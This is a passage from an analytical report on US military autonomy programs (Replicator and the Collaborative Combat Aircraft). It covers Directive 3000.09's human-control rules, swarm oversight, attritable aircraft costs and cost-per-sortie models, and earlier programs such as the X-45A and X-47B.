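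Congress has tried to keep track through three annual defense acts. The 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. The waiver requirement came after Replicator's deadline, so it would not have covered a waiver issued during the program's two years.

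No approval or waiver for either program is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the reports go to committees and the department does not discuss individual cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years since the directive began. When activists asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a defense official would not comment on individual systems. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials still would not name any weapon that had been, or would be, reviewed.

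The offices that support the directive are better documented. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a GAO report that found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten positions. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, roughly the last nine months before Replicator's deadline.

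GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and neither news report links any of them to Replicator or the CCA. The findings suggest that the department follows its own rules unevenly, but they don't show that anyone fielded a weapon that violated the directive.

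### Who picks the target

Most public information about Replicator's weapons comes from their makers. The Congressional Research Service names the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600 as confirmed selections but does not say who confirms their targets. AeroVironment advertises a wave-off function for the Switchblade, which lets the operator call off an attack and choose another target. The concern about jamming also suggests that an operator chooses the targets, because a drone that chose its own would suffer less from losing its radio link, although the jamming may also have affected its navigation.

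The best evidence that the Altius is semi-autonomous is still the 2023 statement by Anduril's chief executive that the operator makes the final decision. The drone's ability to recognize and track targets does not make it autonomous, because the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, identify and rank possible targets as long as a person chooses among them. The Marine Corps has not published the settings it uses. If the Corps added a mode intended to let the Altius pick targets by itself, the weapon would need senior approval as a modified system.

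The CCA is harder to classify, partly because the U.S. Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" in two ways. Its June 2026 contract announcement refers to both "semi-autonomous flight development" and "combat-ready semi-autonomous systems". The flying is semi-autonomous in the everyday sense that a person gives a general order and the software works out the maneuvers. Under the directive, however, a jet that flew itself would be a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot chose every target, and even a jet steered by hand could carry an autonomous weapon.

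The label lets the Air Force signal to pilots, Congress and allies that a person remains in charge. If it is accurate in the directive's sense, the CCA also needs no senior review. The June contracts covered engineering development as well as production, so a review before formal development would normally have been due by then. The Air Force has not announced one, which is consistent with the label, though it might not have announced a review in any case.

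A pilot can delegate a lot without making the CCA an autonomous weapon. An operator may select a whole flight of enemy aircraft as one target group, so an F-22 pilot could order a CCA to attack four fighters approaching from the north and let its software decide which to shoot first and when to fire. The AIM-120 missile, which steers itself toward the end of its flight, also counts as semi-autonomous if crews use it so that the chosen aircraft are the only likely targets within its seeker's view. But if the pilot ordered the CCA to shoot down any enemy fighter that entered a block of sky, the pilot would have named only a class of targets, and the CCA would be selecting the individual aircraft. It would then need senior approval unless the mission fell under one of the exemptions for defense.

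The June announcement does not specify who authorizes the release of weapons. A human operator authorized it in the July 2026 missile test, and the XQ-58s used as stand-ins in Florida sent requests for permission before their simulated shots. The Air Force has not published what a CCA with live missiles would do if it lost contact with its pilot. It might return to base or continue its attack on a target the pilot had already chosen, and either would fit the label.

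| System | Who selects the target | Who confirms the attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Operator | Operator, who can call it off | Maker's claim |
| Altius-600 | Operator, from targets the drone can recognize and track | Operator | Maker's claim, 2023 |
| CCA with AIM-120 missiles | Unknown for combat | Operator in the July 2026 test | Documented for one test |
| Group run by Replicator's collaboration software | Unknown | Unknown | An official spoke only of "lethal effects" |

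The last row is the largest gap. A group of drones that searches together and reports to an operator who chooses the targets is semi-autonomous. The same group becomes an autonomous weapon if its software can send the nearest armed drone to attack whatever the others find. Nothing the Pentagon has published about the software contracts rules out either arrangement.

### Whether the rules fit large swarms

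The directive's definitions work best for one weapon with one operator and an identifiable target, and are harder to apply to large swarms. If one operator supervised 500 loitering munitions and each found a target in the same ten minutes, the operator would have an average of 1.2 seconds for each decision. The directive does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise, so an approval at that pace could still count as a person selecting the target, unless reviewers decided that it fell short of appropriate judgment.

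The operator could save time by approving a whole enemy flotilla at once, as the directive permits. But if the ships scattered, like the tanks in the example from Just Security, the software would have to pick out the ships that the operator had approved. Replicator's boats reportedly had trouble identifying objects in the August 2025 demonstration.

Swarms also complicate the review. Officials would normally assess a type of weapon, but a swarm's behavior depends on how its vehicles interact. Even if each kind of drone qualified as semi-autonomous, the software connecting them could select targets with one drone's camera and attack them with another's warhead. In its analysis soon after Replicator's launch, CSET warned that large numbers of drones would limit how far operators could adjust an attack under way, so the department would need to develop and test significant autonomy or favor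 non-lethal missions. CSET also mentioned the risk that autonomous vehicles might accidentally escalate a conflict.

The department does not seem to have publicly answered concerns about swarms. Its standing reply, as DefenseScoop reported in 2023, is that it intends to operate in a trustworthy way and will not discuss specific weapons. Its strongest defense is the text of the directive. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a reasonable description of what can go wrong in a swarm, and the limits on time and area apply to groups as well as single weapons. A service unsure whether an unusual system needs senior approval can also ask the working group.

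The worry is still justified, though probably not because the directive's text is too narrow. Reviewers could treat all the vehicles and their shared software as one weapon, and it would then work fairly well. Nobody outside the department knows whether they did so for Replicator, or whether anyone asked them to.

### Decisions above the single engagement

Neither program is known to have let software make decisions above the level of a single engagement. People gave the orders in every CCA flight whose command arrangements are public, and even the autumn 2026 formation flight involved only tactics against enemy aircraft. The evidence on Replicator is weaker because the Pentagon classified most of the details, but most of the machines it is known to have bought are munitions and small scouting drones, which have no role in deciding where or when to fight a campaign.

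On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer will lead the command, so the people responsible for autonomous weapons will rank higher, but that does not mean the software will make higher-level decisions.

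Software that assigns tasks to hundreds of vehicles, the stated purpose of Replicator's software contracts, comes closest to making such a decision. *Defining Autonomy*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this software the orchestration layer. It argues that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the directive should cover it. Its definition would include any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether the agent is inside a munition or directs many munitions from elsewhere.

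Some of this can reasonably be called operational. An officer who divides several hundred armed drones among different areas is deciding where to concentrate a force, and the number held back affects what the force can do the next day. Military staffs usually make such decisions for a campaign. If software made them and sent the orders unless someone objected, it would meet the test for delegation at the operational level. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each drone would still appear to be carrying out an ordinary attack.

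The case against begins with the point that an attack by many drones can still be a single engagement. Suppose an officer has 300 armed drones and an enemy might land on either of two beaches. If she orders an attack on the ships off the northern beach and the software assigns drones to ships, it is managing one large attack. The directive's exemption for defense against massed attacks already lets software do something similar when it matches interceptors to incoming missiles. If she tells the software only to prevent a landing, and it sends 200 drones north, sends 50 south and keeps 50 for the next day, it has made the kind of decision a campaign staff makes. Public information about Replicator's software fits the attack on the northern beach much better. The companies' task was to keep vehicles working together under jamming, which does not require choosing between beaches.

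The limits of such software are further evidence against delegation. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's main targeting program, the Maven Smart System, was built for intelligence and targeting and does not plan missions or direct thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time. Drone makers such as Anduril and AeroVironment each supply control software for their own products, which makes it harder for one program to run a mixed force.

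Even in Ukraine, which CSIS considers a leader in this field, a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS predicts that software will eventually handle everything from detection to strike. It gives mixed evidence that this has already begun, saying both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

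CSIS is probably right that the software deserves review, but that does not mean the software makes operational decisions. A program that picks targets for 500 drones can do enormous damage within a single engagement. The proposed definition would close a gap in the rules for weapons, but it would not show how far software has moved up the levels of war.

The argument for upward creep is stronger as a prediction. With a broader order and more data, the program that assigns drones to ships off one beach could divide the drones between two beaches. The change might need little new hardware and perhaps no new contract, so it would barely show in budget or delivery records. The main obstacle is reliability. In 2024 Replicator's drones sometimes had trouble coordinating once they were out of the operator's sight, and a commander who had seen that would have good reason to keep making the choice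 between beaches.

The rules would be a weaker obstacle. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for integrating autonomous weapons into operational planning, but it sets no standard for planning software. The June memorandum goes slightly further by requiring AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. Software that moved forces on its own authority would be hard to reconcile with that definition, but software that drafted orders for an officer to approve would comply, even if the officer had only seconds to read them.

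## Unit cost and the willingness to lose aircraft

Price affects how commanders use weapons, even though it is not part of any test for senior approval in Directive 3000.09. An officer may send a cheap drone on a mission she would never give a pilot. Replicator and the CCA program both depend on that willingness, but the Pentagon has never settled how cheap an aircraft must be before commanders can accept losing it.

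### The meaning of attritable

The word "attritable" comes from wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, according to FlightGlobal. The official description of attritable aircraft, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is "purpose-designed and routinely reusable". DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), from a Defense Department research center, places them on a spectrum between expendable aircraft, which the military intends to lose, and crewed aircraft, which it plans to get back.

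In 2020 the Air Force set a price range of $2 million to $20 million for "attritable" drones, those it could accept losing, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Defines Price Range For 'Attritable' UAS*. Other definitions count sorties, or single mission flights, as TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative* notes. The Air Force's research laboratory asked for one experimental drone to have a design life "in terms of years, not decades", with no overhauls at a central depot, according to Inside Defense. Design life matters as much as price because losing a jet near the end of a short life wastes little.

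Congress has tried to define "attritable." In 2023 the House passed a $10 million cap on any CCA the Air Force classed as attritable, with separate categories for expendable and "exquisite" jets. The Air Force opposed it, and the final law left it out. A year later the House Armed Services Committee complained that the definition "remains ambiguous" and told the services to give dollar amounts for each size of drone. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), by James Giordano and John Bitterman of the National Defense University, still found no definition in statute, regulation or formal policy. Meanwhile the Army was using the word for its Launched Effects drones, which cost about $501,000 each in its 2025 budget request.

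The CCA is a borderline case. At $20 million, it is at the top of the Air Force's 2020 range. Its original target price of about $30 million is above that range, even if the limit is raised to perhaps $25 million for inflation. The House's cap would have excluded it at either price. Military Times' *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that DIU, in a July 2026 request for a cheaper drone, described aircraft costing more than $30 million as "exquisite" and said that relying on small numbers of them was unsustainable. At its original target price, the CCA would have narrowly avoided that description.

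Giordano and Bitterman argue that price alone is the wrong test, and propose a seven-level scale based largely on how quickly factories can replace losses. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, supports their point. By August 2026 the United States had reportedly lost at least 45 Reapers in its war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet, according to Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). General Atomics had closed the model's production line in 2025. By May 2026 the Air Force had about 135 Reapers, 54 below its own minimum, and in September Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, its chief modernization officer, called the rate of loss "concerning".

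At $30 million to $50 million each, 45 Reapers cost between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion. The military kept flying them, so it was willing to lose aircraft that cost far more than any price proposed for attritable ones. In his 2023 testimony on Replicator, *House Armed Services Committee*, Bryan Clark predicted something like this, saying that even expensive uncrewed vehicles may be lost "with little regret". He was right that the absence of a crew matters a great deal. CSET notes that the United States made no overt response when Iran shot down a large American drone in 2019 or when Russia brought down a Reaper in 2023. But "little regret" understates the effect of the losses, because the service is now hurrying to replace a fleet it can no longer buy.

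### What the aircraft cost

Public price information is weakest for the small weapons. In October 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon had not specified the cost of the first Replicator systems. For the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, the closest figure is Aditi Kumar's estimate of $150,000 to $200,000 for American drones of this kind. Kumar formerly worked at DIU. The LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed, costs around $35,000, according to Thubron's *After losing about $1 billion in Reaper drones over Iran*.

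Officials have lowered the CCA's target price since the program's early planning. In December 2022 Dale White, then the general in charge of buying fighters, understood it to be half the cost of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders*. Kendall later spoke of "a quarter or a third", as TWZ's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35* reported. In March 2026 Timothy Helfrich said the program was doing "much better than that", without giving a figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones* puts the goal at about $34 million, based on an average F-35 price of $101 million. Developments Today's *Air Force moves Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production* puts it below $30 million, based on $82.5 million for the Air Force's own version. The choice of F-35 price therefore changes the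 goal by about $6 million.

Niemi gave a figure of about $20 million per jet in September 2026. TWZ's *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost* presents this as a price the Air Force hopes to reach after full-rate production begins. An Air Force spokesperson said the figure covered only the air vehicle, according to Military Times, so a jet with all its mission equipment would cost more. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) estimates $4.5 billion for the first 150 jets, but this can't be used to check Niemi's figure because Shephard derived it from Kendall's old target, and the real contract values are still secret.

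Hopes for Increment 2 are even vaguer. Defense One's *Next wave of Air Force drone wingmen could be cheaper, official says* (2025) reported an official's suggestion in April 2025 that it would be on the "low-end" for both cost and capability. Helfrich said in 2026 that some concepts under study were cheaper than Increment 1 and others more expensive. Defense Daily's *USAF Working on CCA Increment 2 Acquisition Strategy* reported that by August the Air Force was also considering an evolved version of the first jets.

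| System | Stated target price | Latest public price | Date of latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Not specified | $150,000–$200,000 for a comparable drone | August 2025 | Kumar |
| Altius-600 | Not specified | $150,000–$200,000 for a comparable drone | August 2025 | Kumar |
| LUCAS | Not specified | About $35,000 | July 2026 | Thubron |
| CCA Increment 1 | A quarter to a third of an F-35 | About $20 million hoped for, air vehicle only | September 2026 | Military Times, TWZ |
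| CCA Increment 2 | "Maybe half" of Increment 1, then about $15 million | None, since no design has been chosen | Target from September 2025 | Tirpak |
| Massed Modular Aircraft (Reaper successor) | About $10 million, without sensors | None, still in competition | Target from September 2026 | TWZ |
| F-35, for comparison | Not applicable | About $101 million on average | March 2026 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

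### Cost per sortie

If an aircraft has the same chance *p* of being lost on every combat sortie, it lasts 1/*p* sorties on average, and its airframe cost per sortie is its price times *p*. A $20 million CCA with a 5 percent chance of loss therefore lasts 20 sorties on average, at an airframe cost of $1 million per sortie. Individual lifespans would vary widely, with about half of such jets lost by their fourteenth sortie.

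The CCA has no combat record, so the loss rates in the table are illustrative. The $30 million column is a rough allowance for mission equipment.

| Chance of loss per sortie | Average sorties before loss | CCA at $20 million | CCA at $30 million | F-35 at $101 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $101,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1.01 million |
| 5% | 20 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $5.05 million |
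| 10% | 10 | $2 million | $3 million | $10.1 million |

The CCA and the F-35 cost the same per sortie in expected losses when the ratio of their loss rates is the inverse of the ratio of their prices. A $20 million CCA can be lost about five times as often as an F-35 before it costs more per sortie, and a $30 million CCA about 3.4 times as often. If defenses shot down 1 percent of F-35s on each mission, the CCA would be cheaper to send at loss rates up to about 5 percent at the lower price or 3.4 percent at the higher one.

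These break-even rates assume that both aircraft achieve the same thing on a sortie. If the fighter achieves twice as much, they halve. But the Air Force plans to use CCAs alongside fighters, not in place of them. It wants the first increment mainly as a "missile truck", to make up for how few missiles its newest fighters can carry internally, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound*. In that role a CCA may also save fighters. Suppose that two CCAs flying ahead of an F-35 cut its chance of loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. That would save $1.01 million in fighter losses per sortie on average, enough to pay for two $20 million CCAs lost at a rate of 2.5 percent each, before counting the pilot's life.

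The table makes the CCA look better than it is at the lowest loss rates because it leaves out wear. If an airframe is built for *L* sorties, its cost per sortie is the price times the loss rate *p*, divided by 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. Suppose a $20 million CCA is built for 200 sorties and an F-35 for 4,000. At a loss rate of 0.1 percent, the CCA costs about $110,000 per sortie and the F-35 about $103,000. At 1 percent, the CCA costs $231,000 and the F-35 about $1 million. A short-lived jet therefore doesn't save money on routine flying, which is partly why the Air Force's plan to train mostly in simulators and keep some CCAs in crates makes sense.

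A one-way weapon is lost on every sortie (*p* = 1), so each sortie costs the full price. A $20 million CCA would have to survive more than 570 sorties to bring its airframe cost per sortie down to the $35,000 of a LUCAS. The comparison is unfair to the CCA, which flies faster and fires missiles at other aircraft, but it shows that reuse is costly unless the aircraft comes back hundreds of times.

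Cheap sorties can also deplete a fleet. If 150 CCAs each flew once a day with a 5 percent chance of loss, about 32 would be left after 30 days. The losses would total $2.4 billion, which the Air Force could probably afford in a major war. But replacing the aircraft would take about nine months even if factories made 155 a year, the pace implied by the target for 2032. On these assumptions, production is the limit, as Giordano and Bitterman argue, and a lower price would help only if it let factories build faster.

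### Trading aircraft for interceptors

One aim of Replicator was to make an opponent spend a costly missile on each cheap drone. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 million and the defender fires two at each target. Shooting down a $35,000 LUCAS then costs the defender $2 million, about 57 times what the attacker loses. Shooting down a $20 million CCA costs the same $2 million, or ten cents for every dollar of aircraft destroyed. To spend as much as the attacker loses, the defender would have to fire 20 missiles at each CCA, or five if each missile cost $4 million.

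On price alone, the exchange favors one-way drones and is unfavorable to the CCA. The case for the CCA therefore has to rest on what it destroys or protects before it is lost. White seemed to recognize this problem in 2022, when he warned that building to an expected price could produce an aircraft that no longer imposed costs on the enemy.

An opponent's stock of missiles can matter more than their price. If an enemy has 500 interceptors and fires two at each drone, 250 drones will use them all up. Those drones would cost $8.75 million if they were LUCAS, or $2.5 billion if they were the $10 million Reaper successor. DIU nevertheless wants the successor to make an adversary use up expensive missiles faster than it can replace them, according to Military Times. That might work if the aircraft survived many missions, but using it simply to absorb missiles would be very expensive.

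Defenders can also shift the cost exchange in their favor. In the same solicitation, DIU warned of "increasingly low-cost antiaircraft capabilities". If a defender could stop a LUCAS with a $5,000 interceptor drone, the attacker would lose seven dollars for each one the defender spent. A defender who fires a $1 million missile to save a $100 million aircraft parked on a runway has also made a good trade, whatever the drone cost. Clark added that, in the Pacific, China is close to the likely battlefield and can field targets more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States can hit them. Replicator could therefore leave the United States with the unfavorable cost exchange it was meant to impose on China.

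### Costs outside the airframe

The sortie model includes only the cost of the airframe. Fuel, maintenance, ground crews and spare parts cost money whether or not the aircraft returns. If they came to $100,000 per sortie, they would make up five sixths of the cost per sortie of a $20 million CCA at a loss rate of 0.1 percent, but only about 5 percent at a loss rate of 10 percent. Leaving them out therefore distorts the comparison most in peacetime, when losses are rare and the Air Force does most of its flying.

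These costs are mostly unknown. As of April 2026 the Air Force had not decided who would maintain the jets or how to train pilots and maintainers to work with them, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). The manufacturers hope to keep support small. In 2024 General Atomics aimed to eliminate scheduled maintenance and Anduril aimed to automate checks before and after flights, but both companies have reason to be optimistic because they are selling the aircraft.

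Reliability also affects cost. Major General Scott Jobe, who was helping to shape the CCA requirements in 2022, said that if a pilot counts on CCAs and they fail to show up, "we got the cost too low". If one CCA in five fails to arrive, a mission that needs four must send five, so each useful sortie costs a quarter more.

Distance is probably the largest omission for a war in the Pacific. A jet without the range to return from a mission has a 100 percent loss rate. Basing CCAs nearer the fighting would solve that, and General Atomics argues that cargo aircraft could carry them there without burdening the tanker fleet. But more enemy missiles can reach forward bases. If a CCA flew once a day and had a 2 percent chance of being destroyed on the ground each day, a 5 percent loss rate in the air would become a total loss rate of almost 7 percent, and the airframe cost per sortie would rise from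 $1 million to about $1.4 million.

Small drones also become expensive in large numbers. Giordano and Bitterman calculate that using 10,000 LUCAS drones a month would cost $350 million in production alone, and using 200,000 would cost $7 billion. Storing them, shipping them across contested seas and keeping their software secure would add to the cost.

### Why prices rise

Range, sensors and protection all raise an aircraft's price, and each makes the others more expensive. According to CSET's analysis of Replicator, a useful drone near Taiwan should be able to travel at least 50 miles, stay long enough to carry out a task and return. More range requires more fuel and a larger airframe, and better surveillance from higher up requires a stronger engine and better cameras. A heavier warhead does more damage but shortens the range unless the aircraft is also made larger. In one mix of aircraft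 that CSET priced, 50 XQ-58 jets at $6.5 million each cost more than 5,000 small drones at $60,000 each.

The XQ-58 was meant to be much cheaper. In the 2010s the Air Force aimed to pay $3 million or less each for the first 99 aircraft, according to TWZ's *Air Force to test target drone*. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the program proved that a high-performance uncrewed aircraft could cost less than $3 million. CSET's figure of $6.5 million was for small purchases. Large orders would probably have lowered it, but the Pentagon never ordered enough aircraft to test this.

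Officials and companies often estimate aircraft prices by weight. Robert Winkler of Kratos, which makes the XQ-58, said in 2024 that crewed fighters cost $4,000 to $6,000 a pound and that CCA-type aircraft had come down to $1,200. At that rate, $20 million would buy almost 17,000 pounds of aircraft, nearly the weight of an empty F-16, but the CCAs are much smaller. Either the real cost per pound is much higher or Winkler's figure left out much of what the Air Force is paying for. He also said that mission equipment would be the major cost, because the military's sensors were excellent but too expensive for a jet it might lose. A Mitchell Institute workshop in 2022 preferred larger numbers of drones to more capable ones, but it assumed a price of about $1,000 a pound, which the workshop's report called optimistic, and a higher price would weaken the case for larger numbers.

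A Reaper costs between $30 million and $50 million, depending largely on its sensors and weapons, a difference of up to twice the $10 million target for its successor. Niemi told legislators that a modular aircraft could fly without those packages in dangerous areas, according to Aviation Today. That would reduce the cost of each loss, but an aircraft without good sensors must rely on others to find its targets, and so depends more on the coordination software that gave Replicator trouble. The president of General Atomics' aeronautics business called the low end of the target price "a silly goal", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics-ASI CEO throws shade at cost target for new drone*. His company built the Reaper and is competing to build its successor, so he would like a higher limit, but he also knows what such aircraft cost to make.

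Stealth raises an aircraft's price and lowers *p*, its chance of being lost on a sortie, so it is worth buying when it reduces the price times *p*. A $20 million jet with a 10 percent chance of loss costs an average of $2 million per sortie. A $40 million stealthy version would be better value if its chance of loss were 4 percent ($1.6 million per sortie) but worse if it were 6 percent ($2.4 million). Doubling the price is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts losses by more than half. Whether stealth reduces losses enough to justify its price is the main factual question in the argument between Lockheed Martin and those who want cheaper jets, and the answer depends on enemy radars and missiles whose performance is secret.

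Even when stealth is worthwhile by that measure, it reduces the number of aircraft a budget can buy. A billion dollars buys 50 jets at $20 million or 25 at $40 million. At the loss rates above, the 25 stealthy jets would fly 625 sorties before all were lost, against 500 for the cheaper jets, but they could cover only half as many places on the first day. A billion dollars would also buy about 28,600 LUCAS or ten F-35s. The Air Force began one early autonomy project to "break the escalating cost trajectory" of combat aircraft, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, and the CCA now faces the same upward pressure on cost. White said in March 2026 that finding more uses for the jets in place of crewed aircraft "really changes the landscape of how we view cost". That view is reasonable if the extra missions are worth the money, but it can also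 lead to jets too expensive for commanders to risk losing.

### Losing the machine and hitting the wrong target

Discussions of risk in these programs often merge the chance that the owner loses the aircraft with the chance that the aircraft attacks something it shouldn't. If *p* is the chance of losing the aircraft in an attack, *C* its price, *q* the chance that the attack hits the wrong target and *H* the resulting harm, the expected loss from an attack is roughly *pC* + *qH*. Cutting the price from $20 million to $10 million halves the first term but doesn't change the second, because a missile that mistakenly sinks a fishing boat kills the same crew either way.

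Cheaper aircraft can increase the total harm by letting commanders launch more attacks. At a 1 percent error rate, 100 attacks would hit about one wrong target, and 1,000 would hit about ten. Keeping the number at one would require cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent, but cheaper sensors would probably raise it.

The two risks also differ at scale. CSET points out that random failures are acceptable in an attritable system but systemic faults that cause repeated losses are not. Faulty batteries might bring down a few drones, and a commander can plan for that by sending extras. If recognition software mistakes a type of trawler for a warship, every drone with that software may make the same mistake, and sending more of them makes the problem worse.

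Giordano and Bitterman's scale merges different risks. They would score a system on how easily industry can replace it, its survivability, and its sensitivity to the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may shoot, then combine the scores so that "no single factor dominates". They also insist on human judgment throughout. But a combined score could rate a drone as acceptable to lose because it was easy to build, even if its targeting were poor. Reviewers would do better to set a separate limit on the chance of a wrong strike, which no saving could offset.

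Commanders can reduce targeting risk if they are willing to lose an uncrewed aircraft. A pilot under fire may have to shoot before being sure of the target, while an uncrewed aircraft can fly closer, wait longer and be shot down without anyone dying. Low prices may also help with testing. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, which are easier to arrange with small drones than with jets. The first benefit requires an order to wait, and the second requires funding for the trials.

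### Whether cheap machines get more freedom

In the public record, the type of target and the kind of mission seem to explain a weapon's permission to choose targets better than its price does. The Switchblade and the Altius cost perhaps a hundredth as much as a CCA, but their makers say an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Air Force says that a human operator always keeps the authority to release a CCA's weapons, as Primary Ignition reports. Crews flew the Reaper remotely throughout its heavy losses, and the Air Force responded mainly by seeking a cheaper aircraft, not by letting the Reaper choose targets. The Harpy does select its own targets, but its designers could allow that because it attacks radars, which can be detected by their transmissions. This is a small sample, much of it from manufacturers, and the settings that units use in combat are mostly secret.

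Low unit cost more plausibly encourages autonomous targeting indirectly, by increasing the number of aircraft. The services want fewer people per machine. DIU asked for a Reaper successor that lets one operator control several, and tests and simulations suggest that one pilot can manage three to five CCAs, more than the two in the Air Force's notional plan. If commanders then let software choose targets to save time, the cause would be a shortage of operators, and a large fleet of expensive drones would create the same pressure.

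Keeping aircraft cheap can also discourage onboard autonomy, which adds to the price of each one. Clark suggested that the Air Force could use its CCAs for the less demanding job of jamming enemy radars at close range instead of delivering weapons deep inside defended areas. A cheap aircraft might therefore have wide freedom to choose where it flies but almost none to choose what it attacks.

Giordano and Bitterman raise a different concern, that leaders may use force more readily when they risk losing only machines, but they give no example of this happening. The absence of a crew probably did make it easier to keep sending Reapers over Iran, though the losses still alarmed the Air Force. But even if cheap drones make leaders quicker to start a fight, people still decide to start it, so autonomy has not extended to a higher level of decision-making.

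Increment 2 could better test whether a lower price leads directly to looser rules for releasing weapons. If the Air Force buys a cheaper CCA that runs the same mission autonomy as Increment 1 and gives it looser rules on the same missions, price would be the most likely explanation.

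## Earlier US uncrewed combat aircraft that were cancelled or redirected

Between 2000 and 2019 the Pentagon started at least six publicly known programs to develop uncrewed combat aircraft or the software to fly them. By the start of December 2026 none had put an aircraft into regular service. One became a tanker program, another contributed to the CCA, and the rest ended or stayed experimental. Their record is a reasonable starting point for judging the CCA's chances, though six cases are few and any estimate depends heavily on which programs are included.

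### J-UCAS and the X-45A

Through the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, or J-UCAS, the Air Force, the Navy and the research agency DARPA tried to develop one family of stealthy armed drones for airfields and aircraft carriers. The program began in April 2003, when the Pentagon merged the two services' separate efforts. The planned missions were attacks on air defenses, jamming, bombing and long surveillance flights from carriers. According to the U.S. Air Force budget document *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (2006), the services expected to decide around 2012 whether to develop an operational aircraft.

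Boeing's X-45A first flew in May 2002 and dropped an inert guided bomb in the spring of 2004. By that August, two X-45As were flying together under one operator. On February 4, 2005, two X-45As on patrol were alerted to a target, and their software compared their positions, fuel and simulated weapons to decide which should attack. A pilot on the ground then authorized the strike on the simulated site, according to the Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight*. When a second, disguised threat appeared, the other aircraft destroyed it. In another 2005 test, described in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, the pair steered around an unexpected missile site and planned an attack on it, which the operator checked before the attack.

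In 2005, software was already assigning targets within a pair of X-45As while a person approved the attack. The CCAs that flew tactics together in autumn 2026 did something fairly similar, though their task was probably harder because enemy aircraft move and the X-45As' targets were simulated ground sites. Still, the early date suggests that a successful demonstration of teamwork is a poor guide to when, or whether, a service will buy the aircraft.

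The Air Force and Navy took over J-UCAS from DARPA in November 2005. Two months later, in its 2007 budget, the Pentagon split the program, moved $1.83 billion planned for the next five years to a Navy carrier demonstration, and directed the Air Force to develop a new long-range strike aircraft. A Navy admiral told Aviation Week, "We start joint, but we never carry it across the goal line." The official reason was that J-UCAS "does not directly deliver a combat capability", but this explains little because it is true of any demonstration program.

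*Who Killed the Killer Drone* (Axe, 2006) gives two better explanations. The more convincing one, from analysts at Janes, is that the services' needs had drifted apart. The Air Force wanted long range and a heavy bombload, but the planned aircraft could carry only 4,500 pounds of weapons. The Navy wanted a smaller jet for reconnaissance and later for supporting ground troops. Axe's anonymous sources claimed that the Air Force killed the X-45 because it would have made the F-35 look bad. They seem to have worked on the X-45, so they had a stake in that account. Their claim also fits poorly with the Navy's decision to continue, since the Navy was buying F-35s too. The Air Force Secretary, Michael Wynne, suggested that his service might later buy the Navy's aircraft if it worked, according to *We'll Meet Again, J-UCAS* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

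### The X-47B on the carrier

The Navy spent its share on the X-47B, a tailless jet from Northrop Grumman meant to prove that a drone could work from an aircraft carrier. Operators gave it instructions through a computer, and its software flew the aircraft and landed it on the moving deck. In 2013 it made the first carrier takeoffs and landings by an uncrewed jet. On one approach that July, it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield ashore. It refueled from a tanker in flight in 2015, but the Navy never tested it with weapons.

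POGO (2018), a watchdog group, wrote that the Pentagon killed the X-47B program in 2016 for lack of money after spending $1.4 billion, a decision that two former officials called "strategic malpractice of the highest order". "Killed" is only partly right, because the X-47B had already done what the Navy built it to do, and the decision ended the chance for further experiments. POGO also places the Navy's next drone program after the cancellation, but the Navy was already arguing over that program's requirements in 2012, before the X-47B had landed on a ship.

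### UCLASS and the MQ-25 tanker

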